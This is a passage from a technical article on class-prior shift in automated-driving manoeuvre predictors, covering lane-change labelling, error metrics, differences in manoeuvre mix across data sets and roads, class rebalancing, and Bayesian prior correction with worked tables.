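# Class-prior shift and evaluation metrics for behaviour predictors in automated driving

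## What a manoeuvre predictor does and how its errors are counted

To plan its path well, an automated vehicle needs to estimate what other drivers will do next. A car in the next lane may stay there, or it may cut in, moving into the space ahead of the automated vehicle. A manoeuvre predictor is a learned model that assigns a probability to each possible next manoeuvre. Engineers train it on some traffic recordings and test it on others. In these recordings, most cases are lane keeping and a few are lane changes. The share of cases for each manoeuvre, called the class mix, may differ on the road where the vehicle later drives. A change in the class mix alone is called class-prior shift. It affects the predictor's probabilities and some of the scores used to judge it.

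### Between perception and planning

Many automated vehicles divide the driving task among a chain of modules. Kapse (2026) lists five in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*: sensing, perception, prediction (together with decision making), planning and control. Perception turns camera images and distance measurements into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction anticipates what those objects will do, and planning chooses a path that allows for it. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that benchmarks usually give the predictor noise-free tracks and score its forecasts in isolation, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the car drives better.

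End-to-end systems have no separate predictor. A single network maps sensor data to steering and braking. This design is simpler, but engineers can do little to trace a bad decision to its cause. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes the shift toward fully end-to-end designs as still in its early stages. A modular system is easier to diagnose, though a mistake in one module can pass to the next.

### From tracked positions to probabilities

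*Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues, 2019), a highway study from Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University, uses more than 30,000 km of driving, mostly around Stuttgart, recorded by test cars with a front camera and radars. It describes the traffic situation at each moment as a list of numbers covering the target vehicle's own motion, its relation to up to seven neighbours, and road features such as the distance to the next highway approach. The target vehicle is the measuring car itself, because it never drops out of view. The inputs exclude anything an outside observer could not see, such as the steering wheel angle, so that the model remains usable on other cars. The data are still cleaner than what a car would collect about its neighbours.

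A classifier turns the list into three probabilities, say 0.15 for a left change, 0.83 for lane keeping and 0.02 for a right change. The predictor can then report the most probable class, or report a lane change whenever its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. But a path planner needs positions rather than class names, so Wirthmüller and colleagues fit a separate distribution of future positions for each manoeuvre and mix the three, using weights derived from the manoeuvre probabilities. If the probability of a left change is too high, the forecast puts too much weight on positions in the left lane. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) notes more generally that probabilities that do not match observed frequencies can affect planning and change how cautiously the vehicle responds.

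### How a label comes about

No instrument records a driver's intention, so the label for each moment comes from what the vehicle did afterwards. Wirthmüller and colleagues compute the time until the next left and the next right lane change, dating each change to the instant the vehicle's centre crosses the lane marking. They label a moment "left change" if the left change comes first and is at most five seconds away. The same rule applies to "right change", and everything else counts as lane following. They chose this five-second prediction horizon because a lane change usually takes three to five seconds and because other studies had used the same limit. Only the label uses data from after the moment of prediction. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) stress in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* that the model's inputs must all date from before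 that moment.

Kılınç and colleagues let O₁, …, Oₜ be the observations up to time step t and h the prediction horizon. They set the label Iₜ to L if the vehicle changes lane to the left between steps t and t + h, R if it changes to the right, and K if it keeps its lane. At every step, the predictor estimates P(Iₜ = L | O₁, …, Oₜ) and the matching probabilities for R and K. The data come from highD, a public dataset of vehicle tracks from drone footage of German highways, recorded at 25 frames a second. At that rate, with a four-second horizon, each lane change yields about a hundred consecutive frames with a lane-change label.

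Those hundred frames provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because frames a twenty-fifth of a second apart look nearly alike. If one frame is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test data, the test result will be too good. Wirthmüller and colleagues avoid this by keeping all measurements from one driving situation in the same part of the data. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) also use highD in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*. They take only one segment before each lane change they use, ending at a random moment within the horizon, and at most one lane-keeping segment from each vehicle's track.

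Under a five-second horizon, a driver who will cross the line in 5.2 seconds is labelled as lane following, and a predictor that already reports the lane change gets a false positive. Researchers can also define the start of the manoeuvre in different ways. Shi and colleagues place it before the crossing, where the vehicle has drifted at least 0.2 m from the lane centre and keeps moving the same way for at least half a second. The same recording can therefore yield different shares of lane-change labels, depending on the horizon and the labelling rule.

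The task also gets harder as the horizon lengthens, so an accuracy figure means little without its horizon. The more accurate of Kılınç and colleagues' two models classified 99.5% of cases correctly at a horizon of one second and 89.2% at six seconds, on a test set with equal numbers of lane-keeping and lane-change cases. The accuracy of one of De Cristofaro and colleagues' transformer networks fell from 96.7% at three seconds to 82.8% at six.

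### Trajectories in place of classes

Older predictors output three class probabilities, whereas many current ones output several possible paths, each with a probability or confidence score. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large benchmark that uses this newer format, with paths that reach eight seconds ahead. *TrajFlow* (2025) produces six such paths from one second of history. In *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026), each path represents one plausible mode of behaviour.

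Some trajectory predictors still use manoeuvre classes. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines three lateral manoeuvres (left change, lane keeping, right change) with normal driving or braking, estimates the manoeuvre probabilities, and forecasts a distribution of paths for each class. For scoring on the Waymo benchmark, Ettinger and colleagues group trajectories by shape, such as left turns and U-turns, and average the precision score over the groups to allow for the imbalance between them. One could also recover a cut-in probability from any forecast that assigns probabilities to paths, by adding up the probabilities of those that enter the automated vehicle's lane ahead of it. Questions about the class mix therefore also apply to trajectory predictors, even those without explicit classes.

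### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix shows a predictor's errors by counting the frames with each combination of label and predicted class. The matrix below uses invented counts for 10,000 frames. Lane keeping makes up 94% of them, about the share that Wirthmüller and colleagues found in their recordings.

| Actual manoeuvre | Reported: left change | Reported: lane keeping | Reported: right change | Total |
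|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left change | 240 | 56 | 4 | 300 |
| Lane keeping | 190 | 9,020 | 190 | 9,400 |
| Right change | 4 | 56 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 434 | 9,132 | 434 | 10,000 |

Four measures for left changes follow from these counts.

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual left-change frames that the predictor reported: 240 of 300, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of frames without a left change in which the predictor reported one anyway: 190 + 4 = 194 of 9,700, or 2%.
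- Precision is the share of left-change reports that were correct: 240 of 434, or 55%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.553 × 0.80 / (0.553 + 0.80), or about 0.65.

Nearly half of the left-change reports are wrong, even with a false positive rate of 2%, because frames without a left change outnumber frames with one by more than thirty to one. Overall accuracy hides this problem. It is 95% here, but a predictor that always reported lane keeping would reach 94%. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) describes the same effect in highD, where the ratio of no-change to left-change to right-change samples is about 29:1:1. Accuracy stayed at or above 99% for horizons of one to three seconds, while one model's F1, averaged over the classes, fell from 0.94 to 0.88.

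The counts also depend on the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed manoeuvres. When Wirthmüller and colleagues measured how early their classifiers detect a lane change, they set the threshold to keep the false positive rate below 1%, reasoning that lane changes are rare in practice and the system should not report too many of them.

The entries in the matrix are counts of frames. With a four-second horizon at 25 frames a second, the 300 left-change frames would come from only three lane changes. A recall of 80% could mean that the predictor reported each of the three from 3.2 seconds before the crossing onwards, or that it reported two for the full four seconds and the third for only the last 1.6. The second case is much worse for a car that has to brake for the third lane change. Detection times help to distinguish such cases. Wirthmüller and colleagues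 give two, both ending at the crossing: one starts at the first correct report, and the other starts at the point after which the reported class no longer changes.

### Class-prior shift and its relatives

Let x be the predictor's inputs and y the manoeuvre. P(y) is the class mix, and P(x | y) is the class-conditional distribution, which describes, for example, the sensor readings that left lane changes produce. Class-prior shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same for every class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates this with pneumonia. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The highway counterpart would be a stretch of road where drivers change lanes twice as often as elsewhere, but in the same way.

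Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under this kind of shift, a fixed predictor keeps its error rates within each class. The predictor's output depends on the manoeuvre only through the inputs, and for any given manoeuvre the inputs have the same distribution as before. In the matrix above, each row would keep its proportions, apart from chance variation, and only the row totals would change. Recall therefore stays the same. So does the false positive rate, except that for left changes it pools the lane-keeping and right-change rows, so it can move slightly if the balance between those two changes. Precision is not preserved in this way, because it is calculated down a column and so combines rows whose totals have changed.

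Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same, as when traffic grows denser but drivers respond to each situation as before. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same situation leads to a different mix of manoeuvres.

Lane-change prediction does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. Class-prior shift suits problems in which the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the class. A manoeuvre predictor has both kinds of input. The decision to change lanes causes sideways drift, but a slow lorry ahead helps to cause that decision. A road with more slow lorries will probably have more lane changes, and its lane keeping will also look different. Kılınç and colleagues found that the target vehicle's own motion influences the prediction most, which is some reason to treat class-prior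 shift as a workable approximation, though it is unlikely to hold exactly.

"Label shift", "target shift", "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" can all mean class-prior shift, but papers do not always use the terms consistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, gives the standard formula for label shift but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. That is a different problem, which Lipton and colleagues exclude by assuming that every class that occurs in use also occurs in the training data.

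### Why a safety case needs error rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers derive the safety requirements for each learned component from those for the whole system. A manoeuvre predictor's error rates are evidence of whether it meets its requirements, because missing a cut-in can lead to a collision and predicting one that doesn't happen can lead to needless braking.

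## Why the mix of manoeuvres changes from one data set or road to another

Lane keeping made up about 94% of the recordings from Mercedes-Benz test cars near Stuttgart, but that figure is specific to one fleet, region and labelling rule. Some of the variation between data sets comes from traffic, since drivers change lanes more often before a highway interchange than in a tight bend. The rest comes from how people prepare the data, such as when they choose a prediction horizon, discard surplus lane keeping or pick out interesting scenes. These choices affect test results but not the traffic a car meets on the road.

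### Location on the highway

*The Atlas of Lane Changes* (Wirthmüller, Hipp and colleagues, 2021) maps how often drivers change lanes on individual stretches of German highway. The data came from customers' cars, because test drivers who know their route well tend to drive in an unusual way. The cars send sensor recordings of up to 200 seconds to a server. One day of these recordings contained about 1,350 hours of driving and 58,000 lane changes.

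A plain map of the lane changes was uninformative because its hotspots were the places where the fleet drove most. The researchers therefore divided the roads into 200 m links, labelled every moment by the five-second rule described above, and calculated the shares of left changes, lane keeping and right changes for each link. They restricted the analysis to the Stuttgart area, where they had the most data, and to links with at least ten measurement points per metre, which left about 8,600 lane changes.

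Lane changes made up a larger share of manoeuvres at interchanges. Drivers changed to the right more often before a highway divided, as they prepared to leave, and to the left more often after two highways merged. At some interchanges, the increase in changes to the right began well before the division. Long exit lanes or early signs may explain this, and digital maps rarely record such details.

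Curves had the opposite effect, reducing the share of lane changes. On the median straight link, lane keeping took up 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% in the sharpest right-hand bends and 96.4% in the sharpest left-hand ones. Wirthmüller and colleagues call these differences small in absolute terms, but the share of lane changes roughly halves between straight links and the sharpest right-hand bends, from 4.7% to 2.4%. The evidence for the sharpest bends is thin, with 19 right-hand and 26 left-hand links against 1,395 straight ones.

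The frequency of lane changes showed no clear trend with gradient. Drivers rarely changed lanes on the Drackensteiner Hang, a winding climb of about 6 km with a gradient of around 5%. Near Karlsruhe, they changed lanes more often than usual on an even steeper stretch, because an interchange was close by. A climb can also slow lorries down and give other drivers a reason to overtake.

The researchers judged whether lane changes were more or less frequent than usual by comparing them with overall priors of 0.03 for left changes, 0.94 for lane keeping and 0.03 for right changes. These priors come from the earlier test-car study, but the customer data are consistent with them. At five seconds each, 58,000 lane changes fill about 81 of the 1,350 hours, or 6%.

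The values for single links are much less certain. The curve analysis covers about 3,000 links, with fewer than three lane changes per link on average. A link that only just meets the data threshold has 100 seconds of driving data, so one lane change can move its lane-change share by up to five percentage points. The data also come from a single day and a single manufacturer's customers. Wirthmüller and colleagues propose a continuously updated map, which could supply local priors to a predictor, but they expect it to need far more data.

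Location probably also affects what a lane change looks like. Drivers often move left to overtake and right to leave the highway, so near an exit a larger share of lane changes to the right will be exits. These may happen without a slow vehicle ahead that would help predict them. Class-prior shift describes changes in how often each manoeuvre occurs, but not this change in appearance.

### Traffic density, time of day and country

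Denser traffic gives drivers more reasons to change lanes, until free space runs out. *Highway traffic data* (2019) cites an earlier study in which the lane-change rate rose until there were about 10 to 12 vehicles per kilometre per lane. On a three-lane motorway, the rate peaked at around 3,500 vehicles an hour. The German highD recordings fitted this pattern. In the earlier study, heavier traffic brought more changes between the left and middle lanes, but made no significant difference to changes between the middle and right lanes.

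The unit of measurement can affect a comparison of manoeuvre rates as much as the traffic does. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) compare highD with NGSIM, a set of video recordings from the US-101 and I-80 highways in California. They report 0.10 lane changes per vehicle in highD and 0.45 in NGSIM, and attribute part of the difference to highD's lighter traffic and smaller number of lanes. But the cameras followed each NGSIM vehicle for over a minute on average, and each highD vehicle for about 15 seconds. Based on their totals for driving time, there are roughly 25 lane changes per vehicle-hour in highD and 24 in NGSIM. Per kilometre driven, NGSIM still has more than three times as many. A predictor that issues a probability several times a second samples by time, so its class mix differs much less between the two data sets than the per-vehicle figures suggest.

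For time of day, the closest evidence comes from city intersections. *INT2*, by Yan, Li and colleagues, recorded 16 of them with fixed cameras and laser scanners and split the data into a rush-hour and an off-peak domain. Because both domains cover the same intersections, differences between them cannot come from the road layout. The rush-hour domain is the 40% of recordings with the most interactions between road users, rather than a fixed set of hours, though most of these recordings fall between 7 and 9 am or between 5 and 8 pm.

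Yan and colleagues then trained a trajectory predictor on one domain and tested it on the other. For vehicles interacting with pedestrians off-peak, the final position error of the best forecast was 10.1 m after off-peak training and 12.3 m after rush-hour training. For vehicles interacting with other vehicles, the source of the training data made almost no difference (5.4 m in both cases). They suspect that people drive more aggressively outside the rush hour, which would change how each manoeuvre looks. They do not report the share of each manoeuvre in the two domains, so it is unclear whether the class mix changed as well.

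Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of vehicle tracks that contain a lane change. Their models produced shares of 0.32 for China and 0.29 for the United States, close to those in the recordings. But the Chinese recordings show congested traffic, and the American ones are the NGSIM data. Speeds in both were mostly below 25 m/s, while those in the German data ranged from 15 to 45 m/s. Because country, road type and congestion vary together in these data, the figures are weak evidence about national driving habits. The share also depends on how long each vehicle stays in view.

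### Labelling and sampling

With a longer prediction horizon, more moments are labelled as lane changes, so the class mix changes even if the traffic does not. If lane changes occur at a rate of λ per second and seldom follow one another closely, a horizon of h seconds labels a share of about λh of all moments as lane changes. The *Atlas* data contain one lane change every 84 seconds, which gives the following approximate shares.

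| Horizon | Lane-change share | Lane-keeping moments per lane-change moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.2% | 83 |
| 3 s | 3.6% | 27 |
| 5 s | 6.0% | 16 |
| 8 s | 9.5% | 9 |

The true shares will be slightly lower, especially at eight seconds, because the windows of two lane changes in quick succession overlap. A longer horizon also adds moments from well before the crossing to the lane-change class. These look much more like lane keeping, since the car may not yet have begun to drift.

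The mix also depends directly on how each class is defined. Krajewski and colleagues found 5,600 complete lane changes in highD, but only 850 of them were cut-ins from the right in front of another vehicle. A predictor of these cut-ins therefore has a much rarer target class than a predictor of all lane changes. Automatic labelling can also add lane changes that never happened, for instance when a driver swerves around an obstacle or when the measured position is noisy.

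Sampling changes the mix further, usually on purpose. In the test-car study, Wirthmüller and colleagues randomly discarded about 97% of the lane-keeping examples to make the three classes equally frequent, so that the classifiers would not simply favour lane keeping. The resulting set held about eight hours of driving, two thirds of it from the seconds before a lane change. They balanced the test portion in the same way, but evaluated position forecasts on a separate test set with the natural frequencies.

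Researchers can also keep all the lane-keeping data and sample the rare classes more densely. Suppose they take one example every 0.2 seconds before a lane change and one every 2 seconds elsewhere. Lane changes that fill 6% of the driving time then supply 39% of the examples.

Random sampling within each class produces only class-prior shift, because the remaining examples still represent their class. Removing lane keeping by a rule also changes what kind of lane keeping is left. If a researcher deletes stationary vehicles or long stretches of undisturbed driving, the remaining lane keeping is busier than lane keeping on the road. A false positive rate measured on this data may then be too high or too low for actual driving, even if the researcher corrects for the original class frequencies.

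The recording fleet can skew the mix too. Wirthmüller and colleagues note that adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and following distance, was used more in their test cars than in ordinary driving. They assume that it is always off during lane changes, so the extra use would add particularly steady lane keeping to the data.

### How the public data sets were selected

The highD recordings come from six sites near Cologne, which Krajewski and colleagues chose for their typical traffic density and number of lanes. A drone filmed about 420 m of road at a time, only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. The 16.5 hours of video contain 110,000 vehicles and more than 11,000 lane changes, about half of them complete. According to *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes* (2021), only three of the 60 recordings show merging sections,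 where drivers change lanes quite differently.

This selection may help explain why highD has about 25 lane changes per vehicle-hour and the *Atlas* data about 43. Lorries, nearly a fifth of the highD vehicles, may also lower its rate, whereas the *Atlas* covers only one manufacturer's customers. At 25 lane changes an hour, the last three seconds before each lane crossing would fill about 2% of the driving time. The 29:1:1 ratio reported earlier for highD samples implies more than 6%, so it probably reflects how the researchers drew their samples as well as the traffic.

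The mix of manoeuvres differs between Argoverse 1.1 and Waymo, two large benchmarks recorded by sensor-equipped cars. *MEAT* (Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) identifies the manoeuvres in both by matching each recorded track to a sequence of lanes on a map and reading turns and lane changes off that sequence. Argoverse has 240,000 five-second training and validation sequences from Miami and Pittsburgh, each with one selected vehicle to predict, and almost all of these vehicles drive straight on and keep their lane. The Waymo data contain more turns and lane changes. They consist of 88,000 segments of 20 seconds, cut into overlapping nine-second sequences with up to eight selected road users each. The paper plots the share of each manoeuvre but doesn't give class counts. Its plots also show that the training and validation parts match each other much better in Waymo than in Argoverse,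 so a predictor can encounter a different class mix even within one benchmark.

Neither mix shows how often drivers in those cities turn or change lanes. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) explain in *SafeShift* that the creators of many data sets, including Waymo's, search their road-test recordings for interesting scenes, using simple criteria such as traffic density and the complexity of the motion. Even so, most of the Waymo scenes appear harmless. The INT2 researchers went further by removing stationary vehicles and many pairs in which one vehicle merely followed another. They ended up with about 40% following, 20% left turns across oncoming traffic and 40% other interactions. These percentages describe only the interactions they selected, so they are a poor guide to junction traffic as a whole.

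Other data sets use different conditions for training and testing by design. In Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, a competition on changed driving conditions, the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test scenes come from Innopolis in Russia and Ann Arbor in the United States, and include rain or snow. City, weather and probably the manoeuvre mix change together, so a lower score on the shifted scenes does not show which change caused it.

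### The automated vehicle's own influence

A vehicle's driving style may also alter the mix of manoeuvres around it. Automated vehicles tend to keep long gaps to the car ahead, which gives drivers in the next lane room to cut in. If the automated vehicle then drops back to restore its distance, it opens the gap again. A vehicle that keeps longer gaps than the human drivers in its predictor's training data may therefore face more cut-ins than they did, even on the same road at the same hour.

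There is some evidence that drivers cut in closer to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles and 3,172 ahead of human-driven ones in the same scenes. The median distance between the vehicle cutting in and the one behind it was 7.58 m for Waymo vehicles and 9.57 m for the others. The difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds. Waymo vehicles also slowed slightly more in the two seconds after a cut-in, by 2.4 km/h against 1.4 km/h, which is consistent with them reopening the gap.

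None of this shows that cut-ins are more frequent ahead of automated vehicles. Each scene has one Waymo vehicle but may have many human-driven ones within the 75 m the researchers searched, and they do not report cut-ins per vehicle. They suggest that the Waymo vehicles' longer gaps provide fewer opportunities for cut-ins, the reverse of the usual argument. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the Waymo vehicle's spacing from that of the other drivers' intentions.

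Raw frequencies from different studies do not show why the mix changes either. The 706 cut-ins occurred in about 65 hours of selected Waymo scenes, or roughly 11 an hour. In *CAN Coach* (2021), a driver-coaching experiment, drivers encountered an average of 2.6 cut-ins in drives of nearly an hour. But the Waymo scenes came from a search for interesting traffic, while the organisers of the coaching experiment chose a remote freeway. *CAN Coach* suggests studying how speed and spacing affect cut-ins, but it discards the data around these events because there were so few.

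The idea that longer gaps lead to more cut-ins is therefore still a hypothesis. To test it directly, researchers could drive the same car on the same road repeatedly with short and long gap settings and count the cut-ins per hour at each setting. If the hypothesis is right, a software update that changes the following distance could shift the class mix even if the roads and the other drivers stay the same. The predictor could also contribute to the shift, because false cut-in warnings that make the car drop back would open gaps for real cut-ins.

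An automated vehicle's choice of route and lane can also change the mix of manoeuvres it encounters, even if other drivers ignore it. The *Atlas* shows more lane changes to the left just after highways merge, as joining traffic moves across. A car that prefers the right-hand lane will probably encounter more of this joining traffic than one that moves over before the merge.

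## How a predictor learns the class mix of its training data

The probability that a manoeuvre predictor gives for a lane change depends partly on how common lane changes were in its training data. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly to the left. If the training data contain many lane changes, most cars that drifted like this were about to cross the line, whereas if the data contain few, most were only wandering within their lane. A predictor trained on many lane changes will therefore give a higher probability for the same drift.

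### Evidence and prior odds

Bayes' rule separates these two influences. Let L stand for a left change, K for lane keeping and x for the predictor's inputs. In the logarithmic form that Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses, the rule is:

log [P(L | x) / P(K | x)] = log [p(x | L) / p(x | K)] + log [P(L) / P(K)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a left change given the inputs. The likelihood ratio, p(x | L) / p(x | K), measures how much more typical these inputs are of a left change than of lane keeping. The last term contains the prior odds, which depend only on the class mix. Class-prior shift changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio.

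Suppose a certain drift is 20 times as likely during a left lane change as during lane keeping. If both manoeuvres are equally common, the odds of a left change given that drift are 20 to 1, a probability of 95% (ignoring right changes). If the priors are 0.03 for a left change and 0.94 for lane keeping, the prior odds are about 1 to 31. The same drift then gives odds of 20 to 31, a probability of 39%.

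Some predictors keep the likelihood and the prior separate. One of Kılınç and colleagues' models fits a separate distribution of inputs for each manoeuvre, so another part of the system has to supply the prior. A discriminative network, which maps inputs directly to class probabilities, has no setting for the prior and learns it from the training examples.

A predictor learns the class mix of its training data because of the loss that training minimises, usually the cross-entropy. For each example, this is the negative log of the probability the network gave to the class that occurred. If a share s of a group of training examples with nearly the same inputs are left changes, and the network gives every example in the group a left-change probability of q, its average loss on the group is −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = s. But s depends on the class mix of the training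 data. If a developer includes every left change twice, the odds of a left change double in every such group, and the network can match this by adding log 2 to a single constant in its last layer. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs become proportional to p(x | y) × P(y), where P(y) is the training prior.

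### Why developers balance the classes

Lane changes are so rare that a network can reach a low loss while hardly learning to recognise them. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports that the ratio of no-change to left-change to right-change samples in highD is 250:1:1 at a one-second horizon and 80:1:1 at three seconds. The 29:1:1 ratio mentioned earlier is the ratio after resampling. In exiD, a related dataset of highway entries and exits, the ratios range from 8:1:1 to 2:1:1, and the researchers left them unchanged.

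Another reason to rebalance the training data is that missing a lane change may be worse than raising a false alarm. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) gives this reason and cites a study that compared several sampling ratios and found 1:1 best for detecting lane changes.

Undersampling discards examples of the common class. If a developer keeps every lane change and one in 31 lane-keeping examples, the odds of a lane change rise 31-fold for every input, which adds 3.4 to the log-odds. Fithian and Hastie (2013) derive this constant shift in *Local case-control sampling* for any sampling rule that depends only on the class.

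In clinical risk models, the effect of balancing the training data can closely match the formula. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without balancing on ten medical data sets. In one of them, 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease, so balancing should add log(88.9 / 11.1) = 2.08 to the log-odds. The calibration intercept measures the average error in log-odds and is negative when a model overestimates risk. For logistic regression, it was 0.05 after training on the original data and −2.12 after undersampling. Undersampling hardly changed how well the model ranked patients by risk.

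Oversampling repeats examples of the rare class instead. It shifts the prior in the same way and discards nothing, but the model sees the same few lane changes repeatedly and may memorise them. SMOTE, a popular variant, creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. These can be implausible, since a point halfway between a driver overtaking a lorry and a driver leaving at an exit may describe something no driver does. SMOTE can therefore change the class-conditional distribution as well as the class mix.

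Loss weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on rare-class examples by a factor w. By the same calculation as before, the loss is now lowest when the predicted odds of the rare class are w times as high. In deep networks, however, this effect can fade. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights made a clear difference early in training, but the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect.

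A follow-up, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), suggests why. When a model can separate the training classes completely, the importance weights don't change where the boundary between them ends up. When the classes overlap, the model has to make some errors, and the weights determine which ones. Manoeuvre classes do overlap, especially at long horizons, but a large network may still memorise its training set, in which case its effective prior cannot be inferred from the importance weights.

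Developers also combine these methods. Shi and colleagues use balanced batches of training examples, a class-balanced focal loss and a decision rule that penalises missed lane changes more than false alarms. If the loss weights come from the original class counts, the network trains as though lane changes were more common than lane keeping, because the batches are already balanced. A focal loss also reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently, so its minimum no longer lies at the true frequencies.

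Few researchers look for these side effects. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found none that reported calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

### Replacing the training prior

If the developer knows both class mixes, correcting the probabilities takes one line of arithmetic. The network's output for class y is proportional to p(x | y) × P_train(y). Dividing by P_train(y) removes the training prior, and multiplying by P_road(y) puts in the prior for the road. The results no longer add up to 1, so the last step is to divide each by their sum:

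P_road(y | x) = P_train(y | x) × [P_road(y) / P_train(y)] / (sum of the same product over all classes)

This formula requires no retraining. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) credit it to Saerens and colleagues (2002) in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*.

Suppose a network trained on balanced classes gives probabilities of 0.70 for a left lane change, 0.25 for lane keeping and 0.05 for a right lane change. The training priors are all one third, so they cancel out. The table applies the overall priors from the Stuttgart test cars, and then invented priors for a stretch of road just behind a merge.

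| | Left change | Lane keeping | Right change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Overall priors | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Output × prior | 0.0210 | 0.2350 | 0.0015 |
| Corrected probability | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Invented priors behind a merge | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Output × prior | 0.1050 | 0.2050 | 0.0015 |
| Corrected probability | 0.34 | 0.66 | under 0.01 |

The left-change probability falls from 0.70 to 0.08 on an average stretch of road and to 0.34 behind the merge. Lane keeping becomes the most probable class in both cases. The *Atlas* by Wirthmüller and colleagues points out that such local priors change slowly, so a car could download them for a whole region in advance without needing a constant connection.

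The formula assumes that the network's outputs are calibrated for the training mix and that each class looks the same on the road as in training. It also requires the prior that the network learned, which may differ from the class counts, especially after a mixture of sampling and weighting. Alexandari and colleagues therefore estimate this prior by averaging the network's outputs over held-out data from the training distribution. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses a similar approach for image classification. In ten comparisons on two benchmarks with many rare classes, its correction raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

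SMOTE can break these assumptions. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the prior correction on gradient-boosting models (combinations of many small decision trees) trained on SMOTE-balanced data. The expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a new mapping from outputs to probabilities on held-out data reduced it to 0.026.

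Liu hypothesises that the artificial examples caused the failure. However, the same kind of model had an error of 0.082 even without resampling, so poor initial calibration may explain much of the failure. In Andersen and colleagues' heart-disease data, SMOTE gave a calibration intercept of −2.05, almost exactly the value expected from a change of prior alone. How well the correction works after SMOTE probably depends on the model and the data.

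Fitting a new mapping does not always work either. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's scores to probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) shows that the method may be appropriate after undersampling if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on the full data. Otherwise, it needs further checks before developers rely on it.

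In a system that combines predictions over time, the prior can also enter through the transition probabilities. Kılınç and colleagues' second model is a classifier trained on balanced data. They divide its output by the training prior and pass the result to a filter that updates the manoeuvre probabilities at every frame. The filter starts with a probability of one third for each class, then uses transition probabilities estimated from the data, such as the chance that lane keeping turns into a left change from one frame to the next. These transition probabilities imply a long-run class mix, so a developer who moves the system to a road with more lane changes would have to adjust them too.

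### What reweighting did for position forecasts

The test-car study by Wirthmüller and colleagues, which recorded about 40,000 driving situations, allows a direct comparison of raw and reweighted probabilities. The researchers trained manoeuvre classifiers on one part of the data, which they balanced to roughly 90,000 samples per class in each of six subsets. They used another part to train and test the position forecasts.

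The two best classifiers were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers compared several ways of turning the classifier's output into weights for the three position models, one for each manoeuvre:

- use the raw probabilities
- multiply the probabilities by the overall priors, then renormalise
- use only the model for the most probable manoeuvre
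- replace the three models with a single one that takes the manoeuvre probabilities as inputs ("integrated")

The test set contained 20,000 trajectories with the natural class mix. The score is the average log-likelihood, which is higher (closer to zero) when the forecast assigns more probability density to the position the car reached. These are the scores for sideways position.

| Weighting | Neural network | Random forest |
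|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | −7.900 | −7.781 |
| Multiplied by priors | −7.608 | −7.626 |
| Most probable manoeuvre only | −8.793 | −8.369 |
| Integrated model | −7.691 | −7.611 |

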